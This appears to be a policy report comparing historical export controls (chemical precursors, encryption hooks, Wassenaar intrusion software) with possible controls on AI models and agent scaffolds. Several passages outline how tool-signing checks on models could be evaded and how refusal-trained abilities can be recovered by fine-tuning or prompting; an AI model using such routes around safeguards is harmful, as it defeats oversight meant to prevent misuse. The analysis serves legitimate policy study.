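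All four products could be equally good at breaking into a network. Price is a passable measure of how much a product depends on American industry, which is roughly what the de minimis rule is for, but it is a very poor measure of danger. A free scaffold such as SWE-agent can make a product far more capable without adding to its price or to the value of its controlled American content. American law can also cover a foreign product because of the technology used to make it, under the foreign direct product rule, which the 2025 control on model weights adopted.

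### The "specially designed" test

Many entries on the American lists name a product and then add the parts or software "specially designed" for it. The phrase once had few limits. According to a reform proposal in the Federal Register (2011), the munitions list covered generic parts that were in any way "specifically designed, modified, adapted, or configured" for a weapon, whatever their military significance. The reforms that followed, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* began to put into effect for dual-use goods, replaced this standard with a two-step test.

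The first step catches an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance described in the list entry. It also catches any part, accessory or piece of software for use in or with a listed item, a test so broad that a screw in a listed missile would meet it.

The second step releases parts, accessories and software that the first step has caught. In the EAR version, any one of these is enough:

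1. Officials have already classified the item, in a formal ruling, in a way that takes it out of the "specially designed" entry.
2. It is a screw, washer, spring, wire or similar basic part.
3. It has the same function and performance, and an equivalent form and fit, as a part used in a product that is already in production and is either unlisted or listed only for anti-terrorism reasons.
4. Its developers knew that it would go into both controlled products and ordinary ones.
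5. They developed it for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind.
6. They developed it only for ordinary products, or for these and products under anti-terrorism controls.

To use the last three releases, an exporter needs documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans or contracts. The munitions list has a similar test, with its steps in the same order (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). If the first step does not catch an item, the exporter can stop, and otherwise has to work through the releases. The test applies only where the list entry contains the phrase "specially designed". A part that an entry names outright stays controlled however many ordinary products use it.

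No entry covers attack agents as such, so applying the test to them requires a hypothetical one. Suppose the United States listed "autonomous agents for attacking computer networks" and software specially designed for them. The first step would catch a leading general-purpose model because it is software that can be used in such an agent. The model might also have the properties peculiarly responsible for the agent's performance, since most of a current agent's ability seems to be in the weights. The second step would then release the model because the same weights, with the same abilities, already run in programming assistants and customer-service products that no entry describes. The developer could probably also produce years of marketing plans aimed at ordinary businesses.

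A general-purpose scaffold such as Codex would fall outside the export controls in the same way, because people mostly use it for ordinary programming. It would be exempt without the test anyway, because its code is public.

Under the test, a model fine-tuned for breaking into computers and sold only for that purpose would stay controlled, because no ordinary product would contain a version with the same abilities. So would a scaffold written only for attacks, like the framework in the 2025 espionage campaign. But the attackers wrote that framework themselves, so there was no American exporter to apply for a licence.

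Under the release for parts used in ordinary products, a model becomes easier to export as more ordinary products use it, however capable it is. The release makes sense for a bracket or a valve, because a part that anyone can buy for a tractor is not worth controlling in a tank. It makes less sense for a model that can do both civilian and military work. A government that wants to control such a model has to name it or describe it by technical parameters, and accept that the entry will also cover its ordinary uses. American regulators had mostly avoided this up to 2025. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) found that they had concentrated on hardware, and that their few controls on AI software were narrow and applied only to niche models with closed weights.

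### SIPRI's indicators

The Wassenaar lists use similar phrases. They cover software that is "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using a listed item, and they cover technology only if it is "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance. In a 2026 paper for SIPRI, Brockmann suggests that exporters apply these phrases to AI by looking for signs of purpose at each stage of development.

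Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that most would not count as "required", even if a finished model that relied on them was controlled. Training data can be better evidence of a model's purpose. Raw data has no obvious purpose, but people who select, label and augment it usually have a task in mind. For example, a collection of labelled sonar recordings of submarines leaves little doubt about what the model is for. Training choices then shape the finished model, and an exporter can ask how far that model helps a listed item to reach the controlled performance. Brockmann also suggests considering whether integrating the model into a particular system specifically enables it to do things with a high potential for misuse.

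This is easier with arms manufacturers because many collect and label their own data or commission a private data set, which leaves evidence of what they wanted.

Brockmann accepts that the indicators can't replace an ordinary assessment of the item, and that they work poorly for models built for a wide range of uses. Such a model may still end up in a weapon or a surveillance system, but controlling every transfer of these models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Some governments also interpret the phrases more strictly than others, so two countries could reach different conclusions about the same model.

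Agents expose a further weakness. An exporter who examined the programming jobs in a current model's training data would correctly conclude that the developer meant to build agents. But that purpose is civilian, and the same training makes the model more useful to an attacker. Integration is the only one of Brockmann's indicators that covers the scaffold. With an open-weight model, someone unknown to the developer may do the integration months after release.

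Brockmann wants governments to publish guidance on how they interpret both phrases and to extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and buyers. Those controls could apply to a general-purpose model without anyone having to prove what its developers designed it for.

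## Chemical precursors and the first catch-all clauses

End-use controls became a regular part of export law because of ordinary industrial chemicals. In the 1980s Iraq made poison gas, partly from ingredients that foreign companies sold openly for civilian uses. Governments now rank such ingredients by how close they are to a weapon, and back up the ranking with catch-all clauses.

### How close a chemical is to a weapon

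The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and sends inspectors into the chemical industry. It can't ban every ingredient, because factories need most of them. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* instead sorts toxic chemicals and their precursors, the substances that go into making them, into three schedules. (The OPCW, or Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, runs the treaty.)

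Schedule 1 contains the weapons themselves and the precursors nearest to them. Under its guidelines, governments consider whether a chemical could serve as "a precursor in the final single technological stage of production" of a listed weapon. That stage can take place in a factory, in a munition or elsewhere. The wording therefore covers a shell that carries two ingredients separately and mixes them in flight, and a supplier can't avoid it by leaving the last step to the customer.

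Governments must also consider whether the chemical has a peaceful use, because Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or none. Schedule 2 has a similar guideline about the final stage, but it covers chemicals that have some civilian market and that companies do not produce in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that are important for making weapons but that companies may also produce on a large scale.

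These guidelines are factors to weigh, so two governments can disagree about where a chemical belongs. The schedules only determine which chemicals companies must declare and inspectors can check. They don't define chemical weapons. The ban depends on purpose, so an unlisted toxic chemical is illegal once somebody intends it for a weapon.

Trade rules are looser for the lower schedules. An American company can't send a Schedule 1 chemical to a country outside the treaty, and must get a licence and give advance notice to send one to a member. It can get a licence to send a Schedule 3 chemical even to a non-member if the buyer's government certifies the end use.

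Companies sell many of these chemicals mixed into other products, so the rules also need a threshold for mixtures. They set it by concentration, which is a better guide to danger than the price used in the de minimis rule. The OPCW's members decided in 2000 that companies need not declare mixtures containing 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor. A 200-kilogram drum is therefore exempt if it contains no more than 60 kilograms of such a chemical. *Revisions and Clarifications to the Export Administration Regulations* (2001), from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), sets a similar limit for American export licences. A mixture generally needs no licence if each controlled chemical makes up less than 30 percent of its weight. Schedule 1 chemicals and some Schedule 2 chemicals are exceptions.

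For the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2, the treaty requires companies to declare even a weak mixture if the chemical's total weight and the ease of recovering it pose a risk. Member states did not agree on how to apply this test until the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A\* Chemicals* (2009). The United States lowered its own threshold for these chemicals fourteen years later, in the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2023).

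### Iraq's suppliers and the Alcolac case

In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. The Australia Group, which grew out of this discovery, says Iraq had obtained at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several countries began to license exports of the chemicals, but their rules differed and buyers looked for gaps. Australia proposed that they coordinate, and 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985. The group now has 42 member countries, plus the European Union.

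Buyers got around the new rules to obtain thiodiglycol from Alcolac, a chemical manufacturer in Baltimore. The chemical is used in textiles and ballpoint-pen ink, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas. From April 1984, American companies needed a licence to send it to Iran or Iraq. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traces six shipments, totalling 635 tons, that reached the two countries anyway in 1987 and early 1988.

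The listed destinations included Greece, Singapore and Belgium. Exports to Greece needed no licence. The shipment to Singapore left in September 1987, two months after exports there began to require a licence, but nobody applied for one.

In February 1988 Alcolac did apply for licences, for another 118 tons supposedly going to Mexico and Argentina. The application used an alternative name for the chemical, and that name wasn't on the control list, so Commerce Department staff decided that the export didn't need a licence, although the attached literature identified the chemical properly. Acting on intelligence, US Customs stopped the shipment in April. Its officers secretly replaced the chemical with water and let the containers continue through Singapore and Pakistan to Iran. A list of AI models would be open to the same mistake, because anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and release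 it under a new name.

Alcolac pleaded guilty in 1989 to one count, over an order that went to Iran, and paid a fine of $438,000. Courts also convicted its export manager and several brokers. *Aziz v. Alcolac, Incorporated* (Diaz, 2011), an appeal court's ruling on a lawsuit by Kurdish victims of Iraqi gas attacks, notes that prosecutors never charged the company over the shipments that reached Iraq.

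At that stage of the lawsuit, the court had to assume that the victims' allegations were true. They alleged that the order for Iran was about ten times larger than any Alcolac had received. The buyer for the Iraq shipments was a shell company in Brooklyn that was new to Alcolac and planned to order three to six million pounds a year. American officials had specifically warned Alcolac about the export restrictions. The victims still lost. The court held that a company is liable for helping to violate international law only if it acted with that purpose, and the victims had not alleged enough to show that Alcolac did. Export law is stricter with sellers because knowledge is enough to make them liable.

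Thiodiglycol was on the control list throughout, so a longer list would not have stopped these sales. Officials needed to know more about the customers, and they depended on exporters for that information. The GAO found that Customs made almost no spot checks of chemical containers at the docks before mid-1990. Between March 1989 and February 1991, the Commerce Department approved 294 applications to export precursors and refused none.

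### From longer lists to catch-all clauses

Iraq also bought goods that were too ordinary to need a licence. According to *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), a speech by a Commerce Department official, the American government had known about this kind of problem since the 1970s and introduced a catch-all clause for nuclear uses in the early 1980s. It then removed many items from its lists as the Cold War ended, and the number of licences it processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to fewer than 13,000 in 1999. Around the time of the Gulf War, officials discovered that Iraq had used low-level dual-use goods to make missiles and chemical and biological weapons.

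Governments had tried longer lists. By 1989 the Australia Group had identified 50 precursors, but its members had agreed to license only nine of them for all destinations. Some governments handled the rest only by giving the list to their chemical companies and hoping they would be careful. Until 1991 only Germany had formal licensing for chemical manufacturing equipment. The GAO reported that the number of countries with confirmed chemical weapons programmes had risen from about 5 in 1984 to over 20 in 1991, although there might have been more without the controls.

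President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative in December 1990. In March 1991 the United States began requiring licences to export all 50 precursors, except to its allies and fellow Australia Group members, and to export manufacturing equipment to 28 destinations. In August it extended control to any equipment or service that could help someone produce chemical weapons, so an exporter could need a licence even for an ordinary pump.

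Exporters complained that they did not know which customers worried the government. Nilsson says officials created the "informed" process in response, so the is-informed letter began partly as a way to help exporters. In June 2026 the US government used such a letter to restrict AI models.

The initiative also included the rule on U.S. persons. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq* describes the first case to apply the initiative's rules to acts outside the United States. In that case, a man pleaded guilty to arranging a shipment of 30 tons of foreign rocket fuel to Iraq.

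The European Union included a catch-all clause in its first common regulation on dual-use goods, in 1994. The current version is Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821, and the American clauses are in Part 744 of the EAR.

| | United States, Part 744 | European Union, Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons; missiles | The same weapons; missiles able to carry them |
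| Other military uses | Any item for military use in Russia or Belarus; certain items for military use in China and four other countries | Unlisted dual-use items for certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo; parts for arms exported without permission |
| What the exporter has to know | That the use is certain or highly probable | That the buyer intends the use; member states may add grounds for suspicion |
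| What the exporter then has to do | Apply for a licence | Tell the national authority, which decides whether a licence is needed |
| Notice from the government | Triggers the licence requirement | Triggers the licence requirement |

BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* contains the American catch-all clause for chemicals. It applies to every country and to every stage of a weapon's life, from design to repair. It also covers building a whole plant outside the Australia Group's member countries to make listed precursors. Exporters have to comply even if BIS has not contacted them, and none of the usual licence exceptions apply. Officials review applications case by case and refuse any export that would make a "material contribution" to a weapon.

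The two systems differ mainly in what counts as knowledge. The American standard includes what BIS calls "reason to know", so exporters have to watch for warning signs, or red flags, such as Nilsson's example of a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer. The enormous orders Alcolac received from a new customer would probably be enough under the American standard. In the European Union they might be enough only in a member state that has adopted the suspicion standard, unless the authorities had already warned the seller.

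### Help with weapons through AI

Catch-all clauses cover software and technology as well as goods, and CSET argues that they already make it difficult to use American AI models to help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. The clauses apply whether or not a model matches an entry on a control list. For example, if a foreign company planned to pass an American model to another firm abroad and BIS saw a risk that the recipient would use it to develop a missile, BIS could tell the company that it needed a licence, and would probably refuse to grant one.

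The rule on U.S. persons already prohibits Americans from using any AI model to develop a biological weapon. CSET adds that this rule avoids the constitutional problems of restricting publication, because it leaves people free to publish a model.

CSET's argument is strong when someone knowingly helps a weapons programme, but weaker when a company only offers a model to the public. Alcolac's staff dealt with individual customers and could see how much each one ordered. A developer that publishes its weights usually can't tell who will use them, and the scaffold that makes the model dangerous may not exist yet. The catch-all clauses on exports also don't apply to published software.

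A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch its customers, but it has to judge them one at a time. If it has 100 million users and ten of them are working on a chemical weapon, it can be almost certain that someone is misusing its model. But the chance that any given user is doing so is one in ten million, far below a "high probability". The company has knowledge in the legal sense only when it notices something suspicious about a particular account, and it is less likely to notice if the customer splits a project into innocent-looking pieces.

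The government can supply the missing knowledge by giving notice, even to a whole industry at once. In October 2022 BIS used its power over activities that "could involve" weapons to restrict Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China. It issued the restriction as a regulation, so it didn't have to send letters to individual firms. BIS could describe a class of models in the same way, but it would first have to know which models or customers were dangerous.

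The clauses also cover few uses. Neither system counts breaking into a company's network as a weapons use, however much damage it does. BIS separately controls exports for military intelligence in China, Russia and some other countries. That control might apply to an operation like the 2025 espionage campaign if a military agency was behind it, but it would not cover a civilian security service or a criminal gang. In December 2022 Congress authorised BIS to restrict Americans' support for any foreign "military, security, or intelligence service". CSET suggests using this power if officials can't write clear technical thresholds for AI, but when it wrote, the Biden administration had not said how or when it would use the power.

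### A final-stage test for models

A government could avoid the problem of knowledge by ranking models as the treaty ranks chemicals. It might control any model that someone could turn into a listed type of dangerous agent in one further step, without changing the weights. As in Schedule 1, the control would apply no matter who took that step or where. A developer could not avoid it by arguing that its model does nothing by itself.

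Such a rule would be harder to write than Schedule 1, because the treaty names the weapons at the end of the process and no comparable list of dangerous AI agents exists. A government would have to define those agents by what they can do, such as completing an attack on a test network of a stated difficulty. It would also have to define a step, which might sensibly mean running the model in any freely available scaffold, up to a fixed computing budget. The size of that budget would matter a great deal, as it did in AISI's tests.

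Most chemicals are many steps from being a nerve agent, so a test of closeness covers only a small group. But nearly every leading AI model is now one step from being an agent, because its developer trained it to work as one, so even a well-written test would not separate models by closeness. The result would depend almost entirely on how capable the finished agent was. The rule would cover many widely used models, whereas Cremean argues that any future controls on AI should be narrow.

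The final-stage guideline would also be hard to apply to general-purpose models because they have a huge civilian market. It works in Schedule 1 because the chemicals there have hardly any peaceful use. The treaty's approach to Schedule 3 chemicals is a closer match for models. Developers would declare their models, and buyers would promise not to misuse them. Inspectors can check such promises for chemicals by comparing the amount a factory bought with the amount it used or sold. They could not do this for a model, because a buyer who passes on a copy still has the original.

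The treaty's mixture test is easier to adapt. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which hides an ability without necessarily removing it. An official could measure ease of recovery by how much fine-tuning or prompting it takes to get the ability back. If recovery took an afternoon, the official would treat the model as if it had no refusals. The other half of the test, total weight, has no equivalent for models.

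## Encryption software sold without its encryption

The chemical weapons treaty restricts some ingredients because they are one step from a weapon. In the 1990s the United States applied similar reasoning to ordinary computer programs. Its munitions list included strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Officials also controlled hooks, the connection points where a buyer abroad could attach replacement encryption. If a company removed the encryption from a program but left a hook, officials usually refused to allow the export, even though the program could not encrypt anything by itself.

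### Why officials controlled an empty hook

The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter in a study of encryption policy, explains that officials expected strong encryption to spread eventually but used the controls to delay it, because American intelligence agencies relied on intercepting foreign communications. Officials also used licence applications to learn what companies were developing.

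Companies could export mass-market software fairly freely if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion keys. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a single graphics computer costing $83,000 to find the key to a message in eight days. Trying every key would have taken 15 days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same computer would have needed roughly 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key, the length used in DES, a common American standard. Foreign customers had good reason to want longer keys, and a program with a hook would have let them add stronger encryption themselves.

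Government agencies called such a program "crypto with a hole", according to Route Fifty's *Tales from the crypto* (1996). The State Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, considered it to have a latent ability to encrypt. The munitions list did not mention such programs, but companies generally knew about this treatment and did not challenge it. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials reasoned that if many American programs shared a standard hook, one foreign company could sell a strong encryption module that fitted all of them, and encryption would spread on a vast scale.

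BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines an "open cryptographic interface" as a mechanism designed so that a customer or someone else can "insert cryptographic functionality without the intervention, help or assistance of the manufacturer". The government added this definition to the EAR in January 2000, after most encryption had moved to the Commerce Department's control. Signing the added code counts as help, so an interface that accepts only code the manufacturer has signed is not open. An interface that offers a fixed set of encryption methods and key lengths is not open either. The definition also excludes general programming interfaces, which accept both encryption and other functions and contain no encryption of their own.

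Companies could not avoid the rule by shipping products with the encryption switched off. The Commerce Department's *Encryption Policy* (2000), a page of questions and answers, calls this "dormant cryptography" and says that the regulations cover both the dormant code and whatever activates it.

### Kerberos and the NCSA web server

Because officials objected to hooks, cautious exporters removed those too. Kerberos, a login system from MIT, uses encryption to let users prove who they are to the computers on a network. An exportable version called Bones had neither the encryption routines nor the instructions that called them. In *Export request (CJR) filed for Kerberos Bones*, Gilmore (1994) asked the State Department to confirm that Bones was exportable and noted that it contained no "hooks for encryption". Anyone abroad who wanted a working Kerberos had to find every place where the original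 program had called its encryption and reconnect encryption there.

Eric Young, at Bond University in Australia, added his own version of DES to Bones and called the result eBones, according to the book chapter *Kerberos 4*. Because he had written the encryption outside the United States, American controls did not apply to it. The files Gilmore submitted are dated January 1990, and Oxbrow (1990) announced eBones that September in *KB kerberos (export Bones.tar.Z)*. If Bones first came out in January, removing the hooks delayed foreign users by about eight months.

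The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), at the University of Illinois, had left hooks for encryption in its web server. NCSA's *Using PGP/PEM encryption* explains that the hooks let the server call separate programs to encrypt its traffic, and warns that people outside the United States might have trouble finding those programs. In May 1995 NCSA asked the developers of Apache, a web server based on its code, to remove old copies of the NCSA server from their site. According to the developers, the NSA had ordered NCSA to tell them that even hooks to encryption were illegal to export. They removed the NCSA copies and all early versions of Apache. Few sites had used the hooks, so the loss was small, and the developers planned to link to a foreign patch that would restore them.

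The vagueness of the rules probably did more damage than these removals. Gilmore accused the State Department and the NSA of concealing what was exportable so that people would err on the side of caution. One company told the National Research Council that it had stripped all cryptography from a product, including exportable parts that only checked users' identities.

### How Microsoft kept control of the hook

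Microsoft wanted Windows to offer encryption to every program that ran on it, through a standard interface called CryptoAPI. The encryption would be in separate modules, and other companies could write their own. Microsoft told developers that it could not have exported Windows with an open interface, so it made Windows reject any module that Microsoft had not signed.

Microsoft's *CSP Signing Policy* and Chappell, in *CSP Signatures*, a programmer's study of the Windows code, together show how this worked:

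1. The company that wrote a module sent Microsoft a signed certificate saying where it would distribute the module. If it planned to export, it also sent evidence of government approval or of an exemption.
2. Microsoft reviewed the certificate, and could check the approval independently.
3. The company computed a hash of the module, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Microsoft normally needed only the hash and never saw the module.
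4. Microsoft encrypted the hash with a private key that it kept secret. The result was the signature, which the company supplied with its module.
5. Before loading the module, Windows computed the hash of the installed file again. It then decrypted the signature with a matching public key, built into Windows, and compared the two hashes. If they differed, Windows refused to load the module.

The signature showed that the company's export papers were in order, not that the module was safe or well written. Windows also accepted signatures that matched a second built-in key, which a file supplied with Windows NT 4.0 labels "NSAKEY". Chappell warns against inferring from the program who holds the private half of either key.

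In June 1995 the State Department moved Windows NT, with a 40-bit module, to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. Each additional module still needed its own approval, but the operating system did not, and Microsoft expected that programs using it would not either. The National Research Council thought this could benefit everyone, because a handful of encryption companies would deal with the export rules and the makers of hundreds of email programs could ignore them.

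The check was weak because it ran on the customer's own computer. Chappell points out that a skilled foreign user could alter the part of Windows that checked signatures so that it approved everything. The National Research Council had warned that the scheme would work only if nobody could easily bypass the check and Microsoft kept its private key safe.

A check that most people couldn't bypass was still useful for the officials' purpose. Encryption harms an intelligence agency most when everybody uses it without thinking, and the National Research Council observed that even criminals and foreign officials often use products as sold. Officials worried about AI agents have a harder problem, because one group that gets past the check may do most of the damage.

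### What ended most of the controls

By March 1996 the company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. Critics of the export controls took this as proof that the controls had failed. The National Research Council partly disagreed, arguing that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption because few foreign companies built it into general-purpose software and American firms made more than half of the world's information technology sales. But the controls could not stop a major power from writing its own encryption software, and anyone with modest skills could download encryption from the internet.

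The courts were meanwhile considering whether the government could require a licence for source code at all. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written a short encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. Snuffle was a small addition that turned a hash function, which the rules mostly didn't cover, into a controlled encryption system. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued.

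In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, a federal judge ruled that source code is speech. In May 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. The court withdrew their opinion a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without an appeals ruling that binds other courts.

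The government argued that it controlled encryption software because of what the software does, regardless of any ideas the code might express. That argument would probably be stronger for a model's weights, which nobody reads, than for a scaffold, which is ordinary source code like Snuffle.

The Bureau of Export Administration published the new rules in *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). After a technical review, a company could sell encryption of any strength to any non-government customer abroad, except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. It could also sell retail products to governments. Programmers could publish free source code online without a review if they told the bureau where it was, and publishing it didn't count as knowingly exporting to a banned country. The 2025 control on model weights made a similar exception for open-weight models.

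The Commerce Department cited market demand and advances in technology as its reasons, so we can only guess how much the lawsuit contributed. Foreign competition certainly mattered later that year. When the European Union made encryption easier to trade among its members and certain other countries, the United States loosened its own rules to match within months.

### What remains of the interface rule

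The January 2000 rule allowed the export of strong encryption but still restricted open interfaces, except in public source code and in sales to foreign subsidiaries of American companies. A business could therefore export a program with strong encryption to a bank in Brazil, but needed a licence to send the same bank a program with an open interface. The distinction makes some sense because reviewers could examine encryption that was already in a product, but could not know what a customer would later attach to an open interface.

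That October, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export products with open interfaces to the European Union and eight other countries. It also let American companies sign foreign-written modules for eligible customers with limited reporting. Windows still required Microsoft's signature to load a module, but the government no longer reviewed these foreign modules.

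The restriction still applies in much the same form. BIS's *When a license is required* shows that products with open interfaces need a licence for every customer outside a list of mainly allied countries. For customers in the listed countries, the exporter has to submit the product for classification and report sales twice a year, according to BIS's *License Exception ENC*. The encryption rules are more lenient on tools for breaking into networks, which need a licence outside those countries only if the customer is a government. A separate control, however, covers some hacking frameworks.

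Stevens (2008) found in *Quickpost* that Windows still required Microsoft's signature on modules long after 2000. By then, export control was only part of the reason, because the signature also protected users from tampered modules.

### A model's tool-calling interface

A model's tool-calling interface works much like an open cryptographic interface. Someone building an agent can attach any tool to the model, and doesn't need the model maker's help if the model is open-weight. Without tools, the model can't scan a network, just as the NCSA server couldn't encrypt a page without a separate program.

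If a government copied the EAR definition but replaced encryption with another capability, such as attacking networks, most tool-calling interfaces would fall outside it. They can connect a model to a weather forecasting tool as easily as to a network scanner, so they would count as general programming interfaces, which the definition excludes. Without that exception, the rule would cover nearly every leading model.

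Developers could not make a "Bones" version of a model by removing the interface, either. The fixed format for tool requests is convenient but unnecessary, because a scaffold can extract commands from ordinary text and run them. Any model that can write a working command has a usable hook. A developer could train a model to be bad at using tools, but this would ruin it for most customers, and anyone with the weights could try to train the skill back in.

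Encryption software and agents also differ in which part has the dangerous ability. Encryption modules did the encrypting and the programs around them were ordinary, so it made sense to check the modules. In an agent, the model now supplies most of the ability and the tools may be standard programs that any network administrator uses, so a rule on tools would not restrict the model itself.

### What signed tools would do

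Suppose a government let companies export access to a powerful model only if the model worked exclusively with signed tools. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can enforce part of this rule, because its servers receive the list of tools with each request and can reject any tool without a valid signature. Customers can't alter that check as they could alter Windows, because they don't have the software that performs it.

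The tools often run on the customer's computer, as they do with Codex, so the developer's server receives only a description of each tool and the results that come back. A customer could submit the signed description of a calendar program but connect a network scanner instead. To prevent this, the developer would have to run the tools on its own machines or obtain reliable proof of what the customer's machine was running. It would also have to watch for customers who declare no tools and extract commands from the model's text.

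The tool that runs commands is a bigger problem, because signing it would give an agent access to almost every program on the computer. A signing rule might have kept out the security programs used in the 2025 espionage campaign, but only if it had also banned or tightly restricted the command tool, which programming agents need for nearly everything they do.

For an open-weight model, the requirement would have almost no effect on anyone determined to avoid it. The software that runs the weights would have to check the signatures, and since much of that software is open source, a user could delete the check or choose a program that never had one. This would be easier than altering Windows as Chappell described, which had to be done without the source code. A check that users couldn't remove would probably have to be in the hardware. In 1994, Hewlett-Packard proposed a similar control for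 encryption, in which a computer's encryption unit would not work without a stamp-sized "policy card". A hardware check would not help with a model that already runs on ordinary computers.

Honest developers would bear most of the burden. Microsoft's scheme was tolerable because a few specialist companies wrote encryption modules and rarely changed them. Tools for agents are far more numerous, and many are short programs that a business writes for its own use. Any change to a program changes its hash, so every new version would need another signature. A company that updates each of its 40 internal tools every week would need about 2,000 signatures a year. Programming agents also write and run small programs as they work, and each one would either need a signature mid-task or escape the rule.

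A less burdensome rule would require only that a tool's author be identifiable. Microsoft eventually moved in this direction, and its *Authenticode Signing of Third-party Cryptographic Service Providers (CSPs)* tells companies to sign modules themselves with a code-signing certificate, which, as Stevens explains, links software to an identity. Developers could sign new versions of a tool in seconds, and a company that hosts a model could block everything from an author whose tool had turned up in an attack. The company would have to trust whoever issued the certificates, though, and it would learn very little from a certificate in the name of a shell company like Alcolac's customer in Brooklyn.

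## The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added the systems that build, direct and deliver spyware to their dual-use list, but not the spyware itself, the program that ends up on a victim's phone or computer. American officials in the 1990s, by contrast, had restricted both encryption and the hooks that it plugged into. The Wassenaar control is the clearest precedent for controlling a scaffold without controlling the model.

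### What prompted the control

*Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) traces the debate to the aftermath of the Arab Spring in 2011, when journalists reported that Western companies had supplied surveillance tools to governments accused of serious human rights violations. One such tool was FinFisher, from the company Gamma. According to the online law journal Just Security, Gamma marketed it to secret police agencies and told them it used weaknesses in software updates to install itself unnoticed. The Italian firm Hacking Team sold a similar product. The drafters of the new control wanted to curb exports of such tools.

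The free-expression network IFEX reports that the British government proposed the control to target what it called "Advanced Persistent Threat Software". France separately proposed a control on systems that monitor internet traffic in bulk, and the members adopted both.

### One spyware package, part by part

Wassenaar defines intrusion software as software "specially designed or modified to avoid detection" by monitoring tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's other protections. It must also extract or change data, or alter how a program runs so that the program executes instructions from outside.

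Suppose a company sells a police force a package like FinFisher. Under the current wording, the control applies to its parts as follows.

| Part of the package | What it does | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Implant | Hides from the phone's antivirus program and copies messages | No; this is the intrusion software |
| Builder | Produces an implant for a chosen model of phone | Yes, for "generation" |
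| Control server | Sends orders to the implants and collects what they copy | Yes, for "command and control" |
| Fake update | Gets the implant onto the phone | Yes, for "delivery" |
| Unpublished notes on writing implants | Explain how to get past a phone's defences | Yes, as technology for developing intrusion software |

There were practical reasons for leaving out the implant. Each one is different, so a list entry would have trouble describing them. A victim who flew abroad with an infected phone would also have exported a controlled item. (China's October 2026 draft proposes a control on AI-driven malicious code.)

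Many people misunderstood this arrangement. The digital-rights group Access Now partly blames the separation between the definition and the controls. A reader who found the definition first could easily think that Wassenaar controlled everything the definition described.

Governments also disagree about whether to control exploits, pieces of code that use a flaw to get into a system. BIS treats an exploit as intrusion software, which it does not control. Bromley and Brockmann (2026) found in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* that some other governments apply the controls to exploits, unless somebody is sharing one to get the flaw fixed. A representative of a company that develops exploits for spyware told them that the controls covered its exports.

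### The American proposal of May 2015

The European Union added the new entries to its list in 2014. In the United States, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* proposed a much stricter version in May 2015 than the agency eventually adopted. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and almost the only exception was for exports to or for the US government. BIS could have demanded parts of a product's source code. It also planned a presumption of refusal for anything that could exploit a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

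The proposal expressly covered penetration-testing products, which security firms use to find weak points in a client's network by attacking it with the client's permission. To be useful, these products must do most of what a criminal's tools do. BIS also interpreted the entry on technology to include companies' own unpublished research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

That interpretation alarmed researchers. An American who found a flaw in a German company's software might have needed a licence to tell the company how an attacker could exploit it. Because of the rule on deemed exports, a security team in California might have needed one to discuss its own work with an Indian colleague in the same office.

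BIS received almost 300 comments. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups the objections into three: the entries were too broad and described the intended items inaccurately, they placed a heavy licensing burden on legitimate security work, and the control on technology could cripple research. Even Privacy International, which campaigns against the surveillance trade, wrote in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* that the text lacked strong and clear protections for research.

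BIS had expected less trouble because it believed that encryption rules already covered most of the products, and it intended to grant broad licences to certain types of customer. It also admitted that it did not know what the effect would be, and asked companies how many more licence applications they would have to make.

Under the control's original 2013 wording, EU governments granted 7 licences for intrusion-software systems in 2015 and 25 in 2016, so the control entries did not inevitably lead to a large number of applications. But these figures don't count researchers who didn't realise they needed a licence or who decided to keep their findings to themselves.

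### The renegotiation and the 2021 rule

The United States dropped the proposal and went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to change the text. The members agreed to three changes in December 2017:

1. The entries for equipment and software now refer to "command and control" of intrusion software. The old text covered "operation" of it and "communication with" it, which could have included a defender's tool for studying a captured implant.
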